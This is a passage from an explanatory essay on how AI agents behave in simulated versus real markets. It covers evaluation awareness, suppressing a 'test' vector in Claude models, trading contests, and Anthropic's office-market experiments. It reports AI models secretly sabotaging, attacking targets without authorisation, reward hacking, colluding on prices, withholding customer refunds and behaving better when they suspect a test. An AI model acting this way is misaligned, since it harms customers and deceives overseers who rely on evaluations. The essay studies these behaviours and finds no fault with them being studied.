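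Across models, however, the one that voiced suspicion most often, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also sabotaged secretly far more often than any other. Ten of the other eleven models never sabotaged secretly in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that both behaviours come from recognising the scenario as a test, though this would be hard to reconcile with the small gap within Gemini's own runs.

Sorting runs by whether the model thought the situation was real also assumes that it held one belief throughout. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether an OpenAI model would attack targets without authorisation in simulated environments. Astra correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. But within a single run it often described the same targets as real at some points and simulated at others, and it sometimes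 attacked a target that it had earlier called likely to be real. Labelling each run "real" or "simulated" would lose most of this detail. The institute still considers the behaviour concerning, and treats the effect of simulation awareness as an open question.

### Turning the belief down

To test whether believing a situation is not real changes a model's behaviour, a researcher has to change that belief and leave everything else alone. Anthropic tried to do this in February 2026 by intervening on the internals of Claude Opus 4.6, using much the same method as for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

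As a model reads text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic first recorded the activations for pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second described an AI having a conversation. Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves a direction, or vector, that roughly stands for "this is a test":

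v = activations(test) − activations(ordinary conversation)

The researchers pushed the model's activations away from v at every layer. They set the size of the push to a tenth of the average activation size in the middle layer, about as strong as they could make it before the output became strange. They did the same with three other vectors for evaluation awareness, including one from a pair that contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. As a control, they used vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

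Suppressing the testing vector made Opus 4.6 behave moderately worse in automated audits, where another AI model plays out scenarios with it and scores the results. It also wrote less often about being tested. Its rate of misconduct rose above the normal rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Helping users do harm and obeying harmful operator instructions increased the most, while unprompted deception of users rose less.

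The irrelevant vectors had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model alone doesn't explain the result. This is the best evidence here that suspecting a test makes a model behave better. But Anthropic points out that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises people who want to misuse it. If so, suppressing the thought would weaken a defence that also works on real users, and the model might behave no worse in deployment than it did in the original audits.

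Suppressing the fiction vector, which comes closest to simulation awareness, also had little effect on misconduct. But it barely reduced the model's remarks about being tested, so it may not have changed the model's belief in the fiction much. The result therefore doesn't show that this belief has no effect on misconduct.

Anthropic also suppressed evaluation awareness in three agentic scenarios, including one involving blackmail. Misconduct stayed near zero in all three, even where the model wrote much less about being tested. This is some evidence that Opus 4.6 wouldn't blackmail anyone even if it believed the scenario, though it may still have suspected a test without writing about it. Anthropic checked for this in the blackmail scenario by applying a version of the model trained to describe activations in words to 50 random points in each response. By this measure, the model suspected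 a test very often, and still did fairly often after suppression.

The measure may overstate how often the model was suspicious, because one mention of suspicion at any of the 50 points was enough to count a response. If the describing model wrongly reported suspicion at 2% of points, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64% of responses in which there was no suspicion. Either way, the experiment didn't reliably produce a model that believed the scenario was real, so it can't show what such a model would do.

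Another approach is to make the scenario more convincing without changing the model's internals. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave system prompts, tools and code from real deployments to an automated auditor. Their score for how well the audits passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task, did not change significantly. Realism may matter little for reward hacking, or the improved audits may still have looked artificial to the model.

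### Would it matter if the customers were real?

People draw opposite conclusions from the Arena. TechRepublic cautions that the result for Opus 5 doesn't prove the model would behave the same way in a live business. Robbing a bank in a video game is almost no evidence that someone would rob a real one, and an agent that knows its customers are programs may also be treating the situation as a game.

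Petersson replied that people can reliably tell a game from reality but nobody has established that AI models can, according to both TechFeed and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. If a model can't, an excuse that is harmless in a simulation could cost a real customer money.

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured part of this ability, and Anthropic gives the results:

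| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated without a prompt to do so | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the evaluation out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single evaluation as one | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Guessing would score 50% in the second row, so all three models do better than chance. Opus 4.6 does best, although it mentions tests least often. Ranking the models by how often they mention tests would almost reverse the order. Opus 4.6 still failed to recognise more than half of the evaluations it saw one at a time.

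Petersson's worry depends more on how often a model mistakes a real situation for a test, which the table doesn't show. Suppose a model makes this mistake in 5% of real interactions, and 100 out of every 100,000 interactions are tests. The model would correctly flag about 46 tests and wrongly flag 4,995 real interactions, so more than 99% of the interactions it flagged would involve real people. Even a 5% false-alarm rate could therefore leave many customers without refunds if the model acted on each suspicion.

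However, models may rarely make this error when there is strong evidence that the situation is real. In his talk, Petersson copied a real San Francisco shop run by an AI agent, including its full history, and let the copy continue as a simulation. When he asked the agent in the copy whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it was running a very real store. It was wrong, but mistaking simulated customers for real ones is safer than the reverse. This was only one answer, and an agent's answer is weak evidence of what it has detected, given how much suspicion Opus 4.6 left unspoken.

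Petersson seems right that the Arena's misconduct can't be dismissed as play, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could do real damage. But TechRepublic is right to be cautious about frequency. Refunds might go unpaid more often in a simulation than in a real shop, where the agent has less reason to doubt that its customers are real. They might also go unpaid less often, if the agent behaved honestly in the simulation because it suspected a test.

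These experiments all concern misconduct. An agent that matches a rival's price cut isn't doing anything wrong, so it doesn't need the excuse that the situation isn't real. Whether an agent believes the situation is real might therefore affect how often it lies or forms cartels but not how well it competes, though none of the experiments measured competition.

### A version for markets

Researchers could measure this effect by copying one market, including every agent's history and notes. They would tell the agents in some copies that the customers are real people, tell those in others that the customers are programs, and tell the rest nothing. Assigning the copies at random would avoid the problem in the blackmail comparison, where the model formed its own belief about whether the situation was real.

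Researchers would also have to check whether the agent believed the statement that its customers are real, since being told this may itself make the agent suspect a test. Asking the agent directly could also raise suspicion, so they should instead ask additional copies that take no further part in the market. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers could also suppress the testing vector and see whether the two methods give the same results.

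Fable 5's remark was about victims and Opus 4.8's was about punishment, so the design would need to separate the two. Half of the markets in each group could have a fine for collusion, stated in the prompt. An agent that cares only about victims would collude when the customers are programs, with or without a fine, while one that cares only about punishment would collude whenever there is no fine, whoever the customers are.

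The most useful measurement of strategy would be the agent's response to a forced price cut, as in Tran and Yu's tests. An agent that competes the same way whether or not it thinks the customers are real should respond with a similar cut in both cases. This test would also suit Petersson's copied businesses, because he reports that the copies greatly reduce simulation awareness, especially in the first few turns, and an agent needs only a turn or two to respond to a price cut. The copied shop would need a competitor, which the researchers could add before copying it.

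Petersson has already used copied environments for repeated trials, though not to study prices. After a radio station run by Gemini played a song closely associated with Nazi marches, his team replayed the request for it 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. To measure how a model's belief about whether the station is real affects its choice, the team would have to repeat the request in a station the models knew was simulated.

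Detecting a change in how often cartels form would take many more runs than that. If believing the customers were real lowered Fable 5's cartel rate in Andon Labs' other business simulations from 75% to 50%, researchers would need 55 to 60 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

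## Share trading with simulated and with real money

AI agents have traded shares both on simulated exchanges and with real dollars, but it is hard to tell from comparing these trials whether real money changes the agents' behaviour, because the agents' influence on prices also differs. On a simulated exchange, the agents' own orders help set the price, and nobody can lose real money. In the public contests with real money, the losses are real, but each agent trades too little relative to the market to have much effect on prices.

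### How an order book sets a price

Most stock exchanges run a computerized version of Smith's double auction, matching buyers with sellers through a limit order book, which lists the prices at which traders have offered to deal. Under the usual rule, price and time priority, the exchange fills the order with the best price first, and the oldest one first if prices are equal. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same rule.

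*MarketSim*, a simulated exchange modelled on Nasdaq, illustrates its book with these orders for one share:

| Buyers will pay | Shares wanted | Sellers will accept | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96.10 | 1,040 | $96.11 | 1,001 |
| $96.09 | 1,264 | $96.12 | 1,367 |
| $96.08 | 1,225 | $96.13 | 1,305 |

Someone who wants 500 shares at once pays $96.11 a share, and the next buyer can still pay the same price. A buyer who wants 3,000 takes all the shares at $96.11, all those at $96.12 and another 632 at $96.13, which raises the lowest price on offer by two cents. A trader placing orders that large has to consider its own effect on the price, as well as who else might be buying.

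### A share worth exactly 14

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, put language models into a classic experiment that reliably produces price bubbles among people. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so at that price a share earns as much as cash, and no one has a reason to pay more unless they expect to resell at a profit:

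0.7 / 0.05 = 14

Human traders in 19 markets paid far more than 14. Their average price had a mean squared error of 430, so it was typically about 21 units off. Markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were typically off by 0.7, and GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models (all now old), was off by only about 5. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, while Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the shares well below 14.

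A trader can price a share correctly without trading it strategically. During a bubble, paying 20 for a share worth 14 makes sense if somebody will pay 25 in the next period. A trader that insists on 14 whatever the others do will sell too early and miss the rise. The markets of identical copies couldn't test strategic trading, because if one copy works out that the share is worth 14, the others probably will too.

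Henning and colleagues also ran three markets of 24 agents, with four agents from each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them and formed a bubble in the third. The models' average final portfolios ranged from 668.5 for Grok-2 to 689.6 for Mistral Large. An agent that never traded would have ended with about 674 on average, including interest and dividends, so the most successful model gained only about 2% from trading. Most of the agents agreed on the price, so they had little chance to exploit each other.

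### Exchanges with thousands of traders

Other researchers have built simulated exchanges mainly to reproduce the behaviour of real ones. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) had language-model traders react to events such as an interest-rate cut. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) used a simulated market to test classical finance theories on such traders, according to *P1GPT* (2025). The survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes another simulation, TwinMarket, as reproducing booms and crashes, including some that began with rumours.

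*MarketSim* is much larger, with over 15,000 participants, but language models play only the fund managers. A manager uses news, policy documents and company reports to decide on a fair price and a mix of strategies, such as 70% value investing and 30% trend-following. Simple programs pick a strategy at random according to that mix and place the orders. Programs also play the small investors and the market makers, who stand ready to both buy and sell. The language models are too slow to trade on an exchange that sequences events by the nanosecond, so they can respond to rivals only by revising their fair price and strategy mix.

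The simulated prices were within 3.48% of the real ones on average, but prices that move little are easy to match. The paper's illustrative share stayed roughly between $94 and $98 for three trading days, so a constant guess of $96 would have been off by at most about 2%. The tests also replayed past events, including the market debut of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which the managers' model may have read about in training.

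Even a realistic price chart wouldn't show that the agents were strategic. Gode and Sunder's random bidders produced an efficient market without responding to each other, and a suitable mixture of simple strategies could also produce booms and crashes.

### Traders that hold back

The main evidence of possible collusion on simulated exchanges comes from reinforcement learners rather than language models. Suppose two traders learn that a share is worth $3 more than its current price. Every thousand shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all of them. Their options are:

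| What they do | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1,000 | 1,000 | $2.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both hold back | 750 | 750 | $1.50 | $1,125 | $1,125 |
| A cheats | 1,125 | 750 | $1.88 | $1,266 | $844 |

The traders face the same temptation to cheat as two colluding shops. Holding back also makes the price less informative, because it reflects only half of the good news instead of two-thirds.

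Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and colleagues found in 2025 that trading algorithms can learn to trade less aggressively without communicating. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises two ways this happens. In one, the threat of punishment deters each algorithm from trading more aggressively, but this works only if prices don't reveal too much and the traders' private information doesn't give them too great an advantage. In the other, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", a shared learning bias makes all the algorithms trade too cautiously.

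Tran and Yu used their forced-deviation method to test for punishment in a similar market. Their Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from the competitive level of trading to the cartel level. But when one of them traded more aggressively, the other didn't respond, and the deviation was profitable. Short-sighted traders, which don't take future punishment into account, traded even less. The cause was a bias that Dou and colleagues had identified. Random orders from other people sometimes make a large purchase lose money, and an algorithm that then abandons large purchases never learns that they are profitable on average. With very little of this noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

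Language models in the same market also looked collusive for the wrong reasons. One small model learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. Tran and Yu work out how such a habit scores on an index where 0 is competitive trading and 1 is a cartel. With two traders who always order b shares for each unit of value, the score is:

4 × (1 − 1.414b / s)

Here s is the market's depth, the amount of random trading by others. In a deeper market, the same order moves the price less, so competitive traders would order more. Keeping b at 1 therefore gives a score of −1.66 at a depth of 1, which looks fiercely competitive, and 1.17 at a depth of 2, which looks like a cartel. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step and with no special training, did adjust to the depth and traded near the competitive level in both a thin and a deep market.

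Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes a more aggressive possibility from Dou and Goldstein's newer research, in which informed AI speculators coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because a price has risen. In the usual version, the speculators push the price up, wait for these investors to buy, and then sell to them. This works only for traders whose orders are big enough to raise the price.

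### Alpha Arena's two seasons

The best-known trading contest with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Sina's article *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) covers both seasons. In the first, from 18 October to 4 November 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade crypto futures, which let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%.

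The next season, numbered 1.5, moved to US technology shares. Eight models took part in four two-week contests, and each model started each contest with a fresh $10,000, for a total of $320,000. The first contest was a baseline, the second required a defensive style, the third showed the agents their rivals' results, and the fourth allowed high leverage, meaning large bets with borrowed money. The agents lost about a third of the total, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. The agents traded tokens that track share prices, on a platform called trade.xyz, rather than the shares themselves. Sina warns that these tokens can be easier or harder to buy and sell than the shares.

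Models with the same instructions traded very differently. In the contest that showed rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade involved half the account and incurred a fee of 0.05% of the trade's value, fees would use up about 4% of the account over 158 trades and about 30% over 1,418. Bloomberg also reports that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini readily bet on falling ones. These differences look more like the models' standing habits than responses to rivals.

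Grok gained 34.6% in that contest, the best result of the season, and 12.1% over all four, so its other three results must have averaged less than 5%. Seeing the competition may have helped, but each contest ran only once, and Sina notes that nobody can tell whether Grok traded so little because of the rankings or because of the market.

Nof1 has planned a second full season with web search and longer reasoning. It had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina.

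### Too small to matter to each other

In *MarketSim*'s order book, 1,001 shares are on sale at the best price of $96.11. An order for $10,000 buys 104 of them, about a tenth, so the next buyer pays the same price. If all eight Alpha Arena agents spent their $10,000 on this share at once, they would buy 832 shares and still leave the price unchanged. Each agent is a price-taker, a trader too small for its orders to move the price. An agent that borrowed enough to hold 20 times its account, the limit in Alpha Arena's first season, could buy 2,080 shares and raise the price by one cent.

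Shares in a company like Nvidia trade in far larger volumes than this, though a token that tracks Nvidia may not. Either way, one agent's best trade hardly depended on what the other seven did. Showing the agents their rivals' results doesn't change that, because a rival's account balance doesn't affect the price of Tesla.

An agent could use the rankings in two ways. It could copy the leader, which is learning from others but not competing with them. Or it could try to finish first, in which case an agent in last place should gamble, since further losses can't lower its rank. Only the second use would be strategic, and it would make sense only if the goal were to win rather than to make money.

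Agents that trade too little to move a price alone can still move it together. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe a three-week contest that their own company ran in early 2026. Users funded 3,505 agents with real cryptocurrency. The agents all ran on the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, or joke cryptocurrencies. The average transaction was about $67, but on 1 March, 1,544 agents bought the same coin within an hour, at up to 441 purchases a minute, or nearly $30,000 a minute at the average size. Only 16% of the accounts finished in profit.

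This contest had real stakes, and the agents' best choices depended on each other, because a coin is a good purchase only if others will buy it later. But the contest doesn't show that the agents understood this. Copies of one model often act alike, and an agent that anticipated the rush would have bought early or stayed out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that although the mistakes of random traders tend to cancel out, those of agents running the same model may not.

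The agents' holdings also became more alike during the contest, with the average overlap between two portfolios rising from 0.30 to 0.47. However, the organisers periodically removed the weakest coin, and having fewer coins to choose from would by itself increase the overlap.

In a later system from the same company, a detail of the display led agents to make similar choices. The agents saw a list of the three coins or other assets that had risen most, and they picked assets that just made the list 1.75 times as often as those that just missed it. They also used about five times leverage in both calm and volatile markets, which suggests they weren't adapting to risk.

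### What two weeks of trading can show

Luck dominates short contests because random gains and losses grow faster at first than the benefits of skill. Suppose a share typically rises or falls by 2% a day. Over ten trading days, some of these moves cancel, and the typical total is:

2% × √10 ≈ 6.3%

An excellent trader who beats the market by 10% a year beats it by about 0.4% over the same ten days, so the typical effect of luck is about 16 times as large as that of skill. The gain from skill grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of time, so the trader would need about 40 years for the first to be twice the second.

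Leverage enlarges gains and losses without making them better evidence of skill. If eight traders with no skill held unrelated positions at three times leverage, the luckiest would gain about 27% on average before fees, so a gain of 34.6% by one of eight models is weak evidence of skill.

Barton and colleagues saw the same problem when they ran identical agents 15 minutes apart. In one pair, the first agent lost $88 and the second made $21. In another pair, one agent made $17 and the other lost $38.

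The losses are somewhat harder to blame on luck than the rankings. The blogger Jim Moran tracked 11 public trading contests, and the median model made money in only two. If the median were equally likely to gain or lose, it would make money in two or fewer contests about 3% of the time. Some of the contests may have covered the same weeks, which would make this result less surprising, but fees and frequent trading probably hurt most models. Bloomberg reports that every contest had at least one profitable model, which means little because almost any group of gamblers includes a winner.

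Researchers usually get around short trials by testing a strategy on years of past prices. With language models, the training data can include what happened next. A model asked in 2026 to trade as if it were March 2020 has already been trained on text about the crash, and telling it to forget doesn't remove that knowledge. Financial researchers call this lookahead bias, but it doesn't guarantee good results. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 2025 prices to test six methods built on language models, and all six lost money. It is unclear how much the models' training data covered 2025, which is part of the problem with such tests.

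### The same trader on paper and with real money

In paper trading, an agent trades imaginary money at live prices, so it can't know the future. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) used a paper account with real prices, delays and rejected orders. The account lacked only the effect of the agent's orders on the market. That effect is close to zero for a small account, so the agent has little reason to trade differently with real money.

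Yu and colleagues made the closest comparison so far. They ran four trading methods on the same cryptocurrency exchange from 24 August to 21 September 2026, with both simulated and real money, and also calculated what each would have earned in a simulation using the recorded prices. One of the methods, Qwen, is a language model, and the other three are machine-learning programs that forecast prices.

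| Method | Recorded prices | Paper account | Real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +6.18% | +10.10% | +3.72% |
| LSTM | −2.25% | −0.48% | −0.33% |
| TRA | −9.21% | −10.82% | −14.74% |
| XGBoost | −3.60% | +0.34% | −0.79% |

Three of the four models did worse with real money, and Qwen had the largest drop. All of them did worse than buying and holding Bitcoin, which gained 11.63%.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the exchange carried out the orders. The average gap between the price a method intended and the price it got rose about sixfold, from 0.31 to 1.86 (per thousand in their table of live results, but percent in their text). For Qwen, the live gap was 1.13 per thousand, or about 0.11%. If every gap had been to its disadvantage, Qwen would have needed about 56 trades of its whole account to lose 6.4 percentage points this way. Qwen also took an average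 of 151 seconds to turn a decision into a trade, long enough for a cryptocurrency's price to move. The fees were the same in all three versions, so they can't explain the difference unless Qwen traded more often in one of them.

Chance is at least as plausible an explanation for the gap between Qwen's paper and real-money returns. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so two paper accounts running Qwen would also have had different returns. Over the longer period from June to September, Qwen gained 37.8% on paper and 11.4% in the simulation on recorded prices. Neither involved real money, yet the gap was four times as large as the one between paper and real money. To measure what real money changes, Yu and colleagues would need several accounts of each kind.

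Prediction markets offer a less direct comparison. On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, such as New York reaching a certain temperature. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi. Over 57 days, the models lost between 16% and 31%. Four newer models then traded with simulated money for three days, with returns on Kalshi between −4.1% and +1.2%. Because the models were different, the period was much shorter, and one of the newer models made no trades, the better simulated results are almost no evidence about the effect of real money.

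The experiment does show how paper trading can overstate an agent's performance. Every paper order went through, but the exchange often rejected real-money orders because nobody would take the other side. Suppose an agent correctly thinks that a contract selling for 60 cents is worth 70, and orders 1,000. Its expected profit is $100 on paper, but only $5 with real money if just 50 contracts are for sale. A rejected order also changes what the agent sees next, so its later decisions can differ even if it doesn't know the money is real.

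The exchange seems to have mattered more than whether the money was real. The same six models also traded with real money on Polymarket for four weeks and lost only 1.1% on average. They could search for their own markets on Polymarket, while on Kalshi they had a fixed list and mostly bet on the weather. They also traded much less on Polymarket, and one model didn't trade at all.

Several other projects used both kinds of money without making a fair comparison. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports on a system that traded on paper until 20 July 2026 and then placed 483 real orders by late August, so any change in its results could reflect a change in the market. Barton and colleagues' later system had mostly paper accounts and a few real ones, but they analysed the two kinds together. The paper accounts paid no funding costs, always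 traded at the displayed price, and could lose about twice as much as the real ones before the system closed a position. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a paper contest in US shares that started on 19 November 2025, a day before Alpha Arena's share season, with the same $10,000 per agent. But the agents in the paper contest traded actual shares and funds once an hour, under different instructions.

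Real money may change the owner's behaviour more than the agent's. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who gave his trading agent $100,000 in a simulated account. When it kept choosing safe, well-known companies, he repeatedly pushed it toward riskier trades, and it made about 7% in 30 days. He later gave it about $30 of real money to trade on Kalshi, and it lost all of it.

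## Real goods and real shops

The agents in the public trading contests traded too little to move prices. When two agents negotiate the sale of a snowboard, however, they set its price, and a person receives the snowboard. Anthropic and Andon Labs have run several trials like this, in which an agent's actions cause people to gain or lose goods, money or working hours.

### Four copies of one market

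Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how the agent should bargain. The answers shaped the agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings and haggled for a week on Slack, an office messaging service, and nobody could approve or stop a deal. Afterwards people met to exchange the goods. Each received a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

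Vernon Smith had to give his traders their values on cards. Here the values were the participants' own, which makes the bargaining more realistic but means nobody can calculate how close the market came to the best possible result.

Anthropic ran the market four times at once, with the same people and belongings:

| Run | Models behind the agents | Did people exchange the goods? | Could people watch on Slack? |
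|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, at random | No | Yes |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | All Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was its smallest. In Run A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Some 44 items sold in both mixed runs, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent, and the Opus agent got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic estimates from all 782 deals in the four runs that an Opus seller gets $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and that an Opus buyer pays $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A typical participant's agent made five or six deals per run, so the price advantage was roughly $15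 a person. Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents.

The raw averages exaggerate the gap. Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. The estimate that compares like with like is less than half of that $5.55 difference, so the rest probably reflects differences in what people bought. Anthropic acknowledges that even the lower estimate could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

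### Did anyone notice?

Participants didn't seem to notice that a weaker model had cost them money. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But if the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, an average near 4 can hide unfair deals. An agent that sells at high prices and buys at low ones would produce unfair deals in both directions, and the ratings would cancel out.

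The rankings are more direct. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the results of their Opus run. Chance could easily produce a 17 to 11 split, but even if 61% of people do prefer what Opus gets them, a sample of 28 would fail to detect it more than 80% of the time. People were also comparing different sets of goods. Someone who got a lamp in one run and a keyboard in the other would mostly be comparing the two items, whatever each had cost.

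Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents could lose out in real markets without realising it. The price differences make this a reasonable worry, but the survey is too small to show that these people wouldn't notice.

### A ruby and a broken bike

A seller can get a better price without a better strategy. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. Opus had opened at $60 and Haiku at $40, so $20 of the $30 gap existed before any buyer replied. A seller that always asks for more would get that part without responding to buyers. The remaining $10 is better evidence of adaptation, since Opus let several interested buyers bid the price up while Haiku let a buyer talk it down.

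A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Even in the Opus deal, both sides bargained poorly. Before anyone had named a price, the buyer's agent, talking like an unlucky cowboy at its owner's request, announced that it had up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they split the difference. A seller that expects to split the difference should start higher. If it had asked for $95 and the buyer's agent had still offered $55, the midpoint would have been $75, well within the buyer's disclosed budget.

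Asking an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more for their items, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, the difference was about $1, well within the range of chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less either. People chose their own instructions, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of an aggressive prompt from the effect of the kind of person who asks for one.

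### Books that people wanted to give away

A researcher can separate the two by keeping the people and changing the prompts, as Anthropic did in its next experiment, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then tried to trade each person's book for one they would like better. Each person also ranked ten books, which gave Anthropic a measure of people's preferences that didn't depend on the agent, something it had lacked in Project Deal.

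The agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents got about 27 right, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

It is still a weak basis for trading. Suppose two agents consider a swap that is equally likely to help or hurt each owner, and each agent has a 61% chance of correctly judging which book its owner would prefer. If the agents' errors are unrelated, a swap that both approve leaves both owners better off only 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). Random swaps would do so 25% of the time. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners.

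Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is stronger evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because the same people and books appeared under each instruction and the repeats average out much of the randomness in the models' answers. The result is surprising because small changes of wording moved prices a lot in the pricing markets. Those sellers interacted for 300 periods and passed notes to their successors, whereas a negotiation over a book may end before the prompt's effect can build up.

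These re-runs are simulations based on a real market. The preferences come from real people who wanted a book, so a score means more than it would with invented customers, and Anthropic can test a new model without assembling six offices again. But re-runs add no new people, so if one office happened to be full of science-fiction readers, every re-run of its trading floor would reflect their tastes. A hundred re-runs would only give a more precise result for those readers.

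The readers also cannot respond in a re-run. Someone who took home a dull book might give the next agent more detail, refuse to use an agent again, or lie about their tastes to get a better deal. Holding these reactions fixed allows a clean comparison between models but excludes much of what real stakes could change. Nobody had much at stake in the original trade either, since people had come to get rid of the books.

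### The fridge in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month in 2025 when an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was prompted to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Employees paid real money, could message Claudius on Slack, and could respond to it however they liked.

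Even this shop was partly staged. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. The agent discovered some of these deceptions, including that it was using Slack rather than the email its instructions had described. So an agent can have some reason to doubt its surroundings even when the customers and drinks are real.

Claudius lost money. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, although the six-pack sells online for $15. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, for less than it had paid. It offered employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were employees. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

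Claudius also failed at a simple problem of price competition. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that contained the same drink for free. It could not profitably undercut a free drink, so its best response was to use the shelf for something else. A customer explained this, but Claudius carried on selling the Coke Zero. Opus 4.8 showed the same weakness in the Vending-Bench Arena simulation, where it kept the price of its Coke up after sales had stopped.

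The shop did better in a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had made many changes, including switching to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, showing the agent what each item had cost, and making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic thinks these checks were among the most effective changes. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

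One of the changes was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many.

The extra refunds could have cost more than the shop saved by giving fewer discounts. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, for a total of $300. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the total would be $340. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and seem to have shared its tendency to please, so Cash mostly replaced discounts with refunds.

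That generosity is the opposite of what Andon Labs later saw in the Arena, where Opus 5 paid customers almost nothing in refunds. But Opus 5 is a much newer model, under its prompt only the final balance counted, and its customers couldn't keep arguing in the office chat. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the contrast doesn't show that agents treat people better when the people are real.

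### Customers with better tricks

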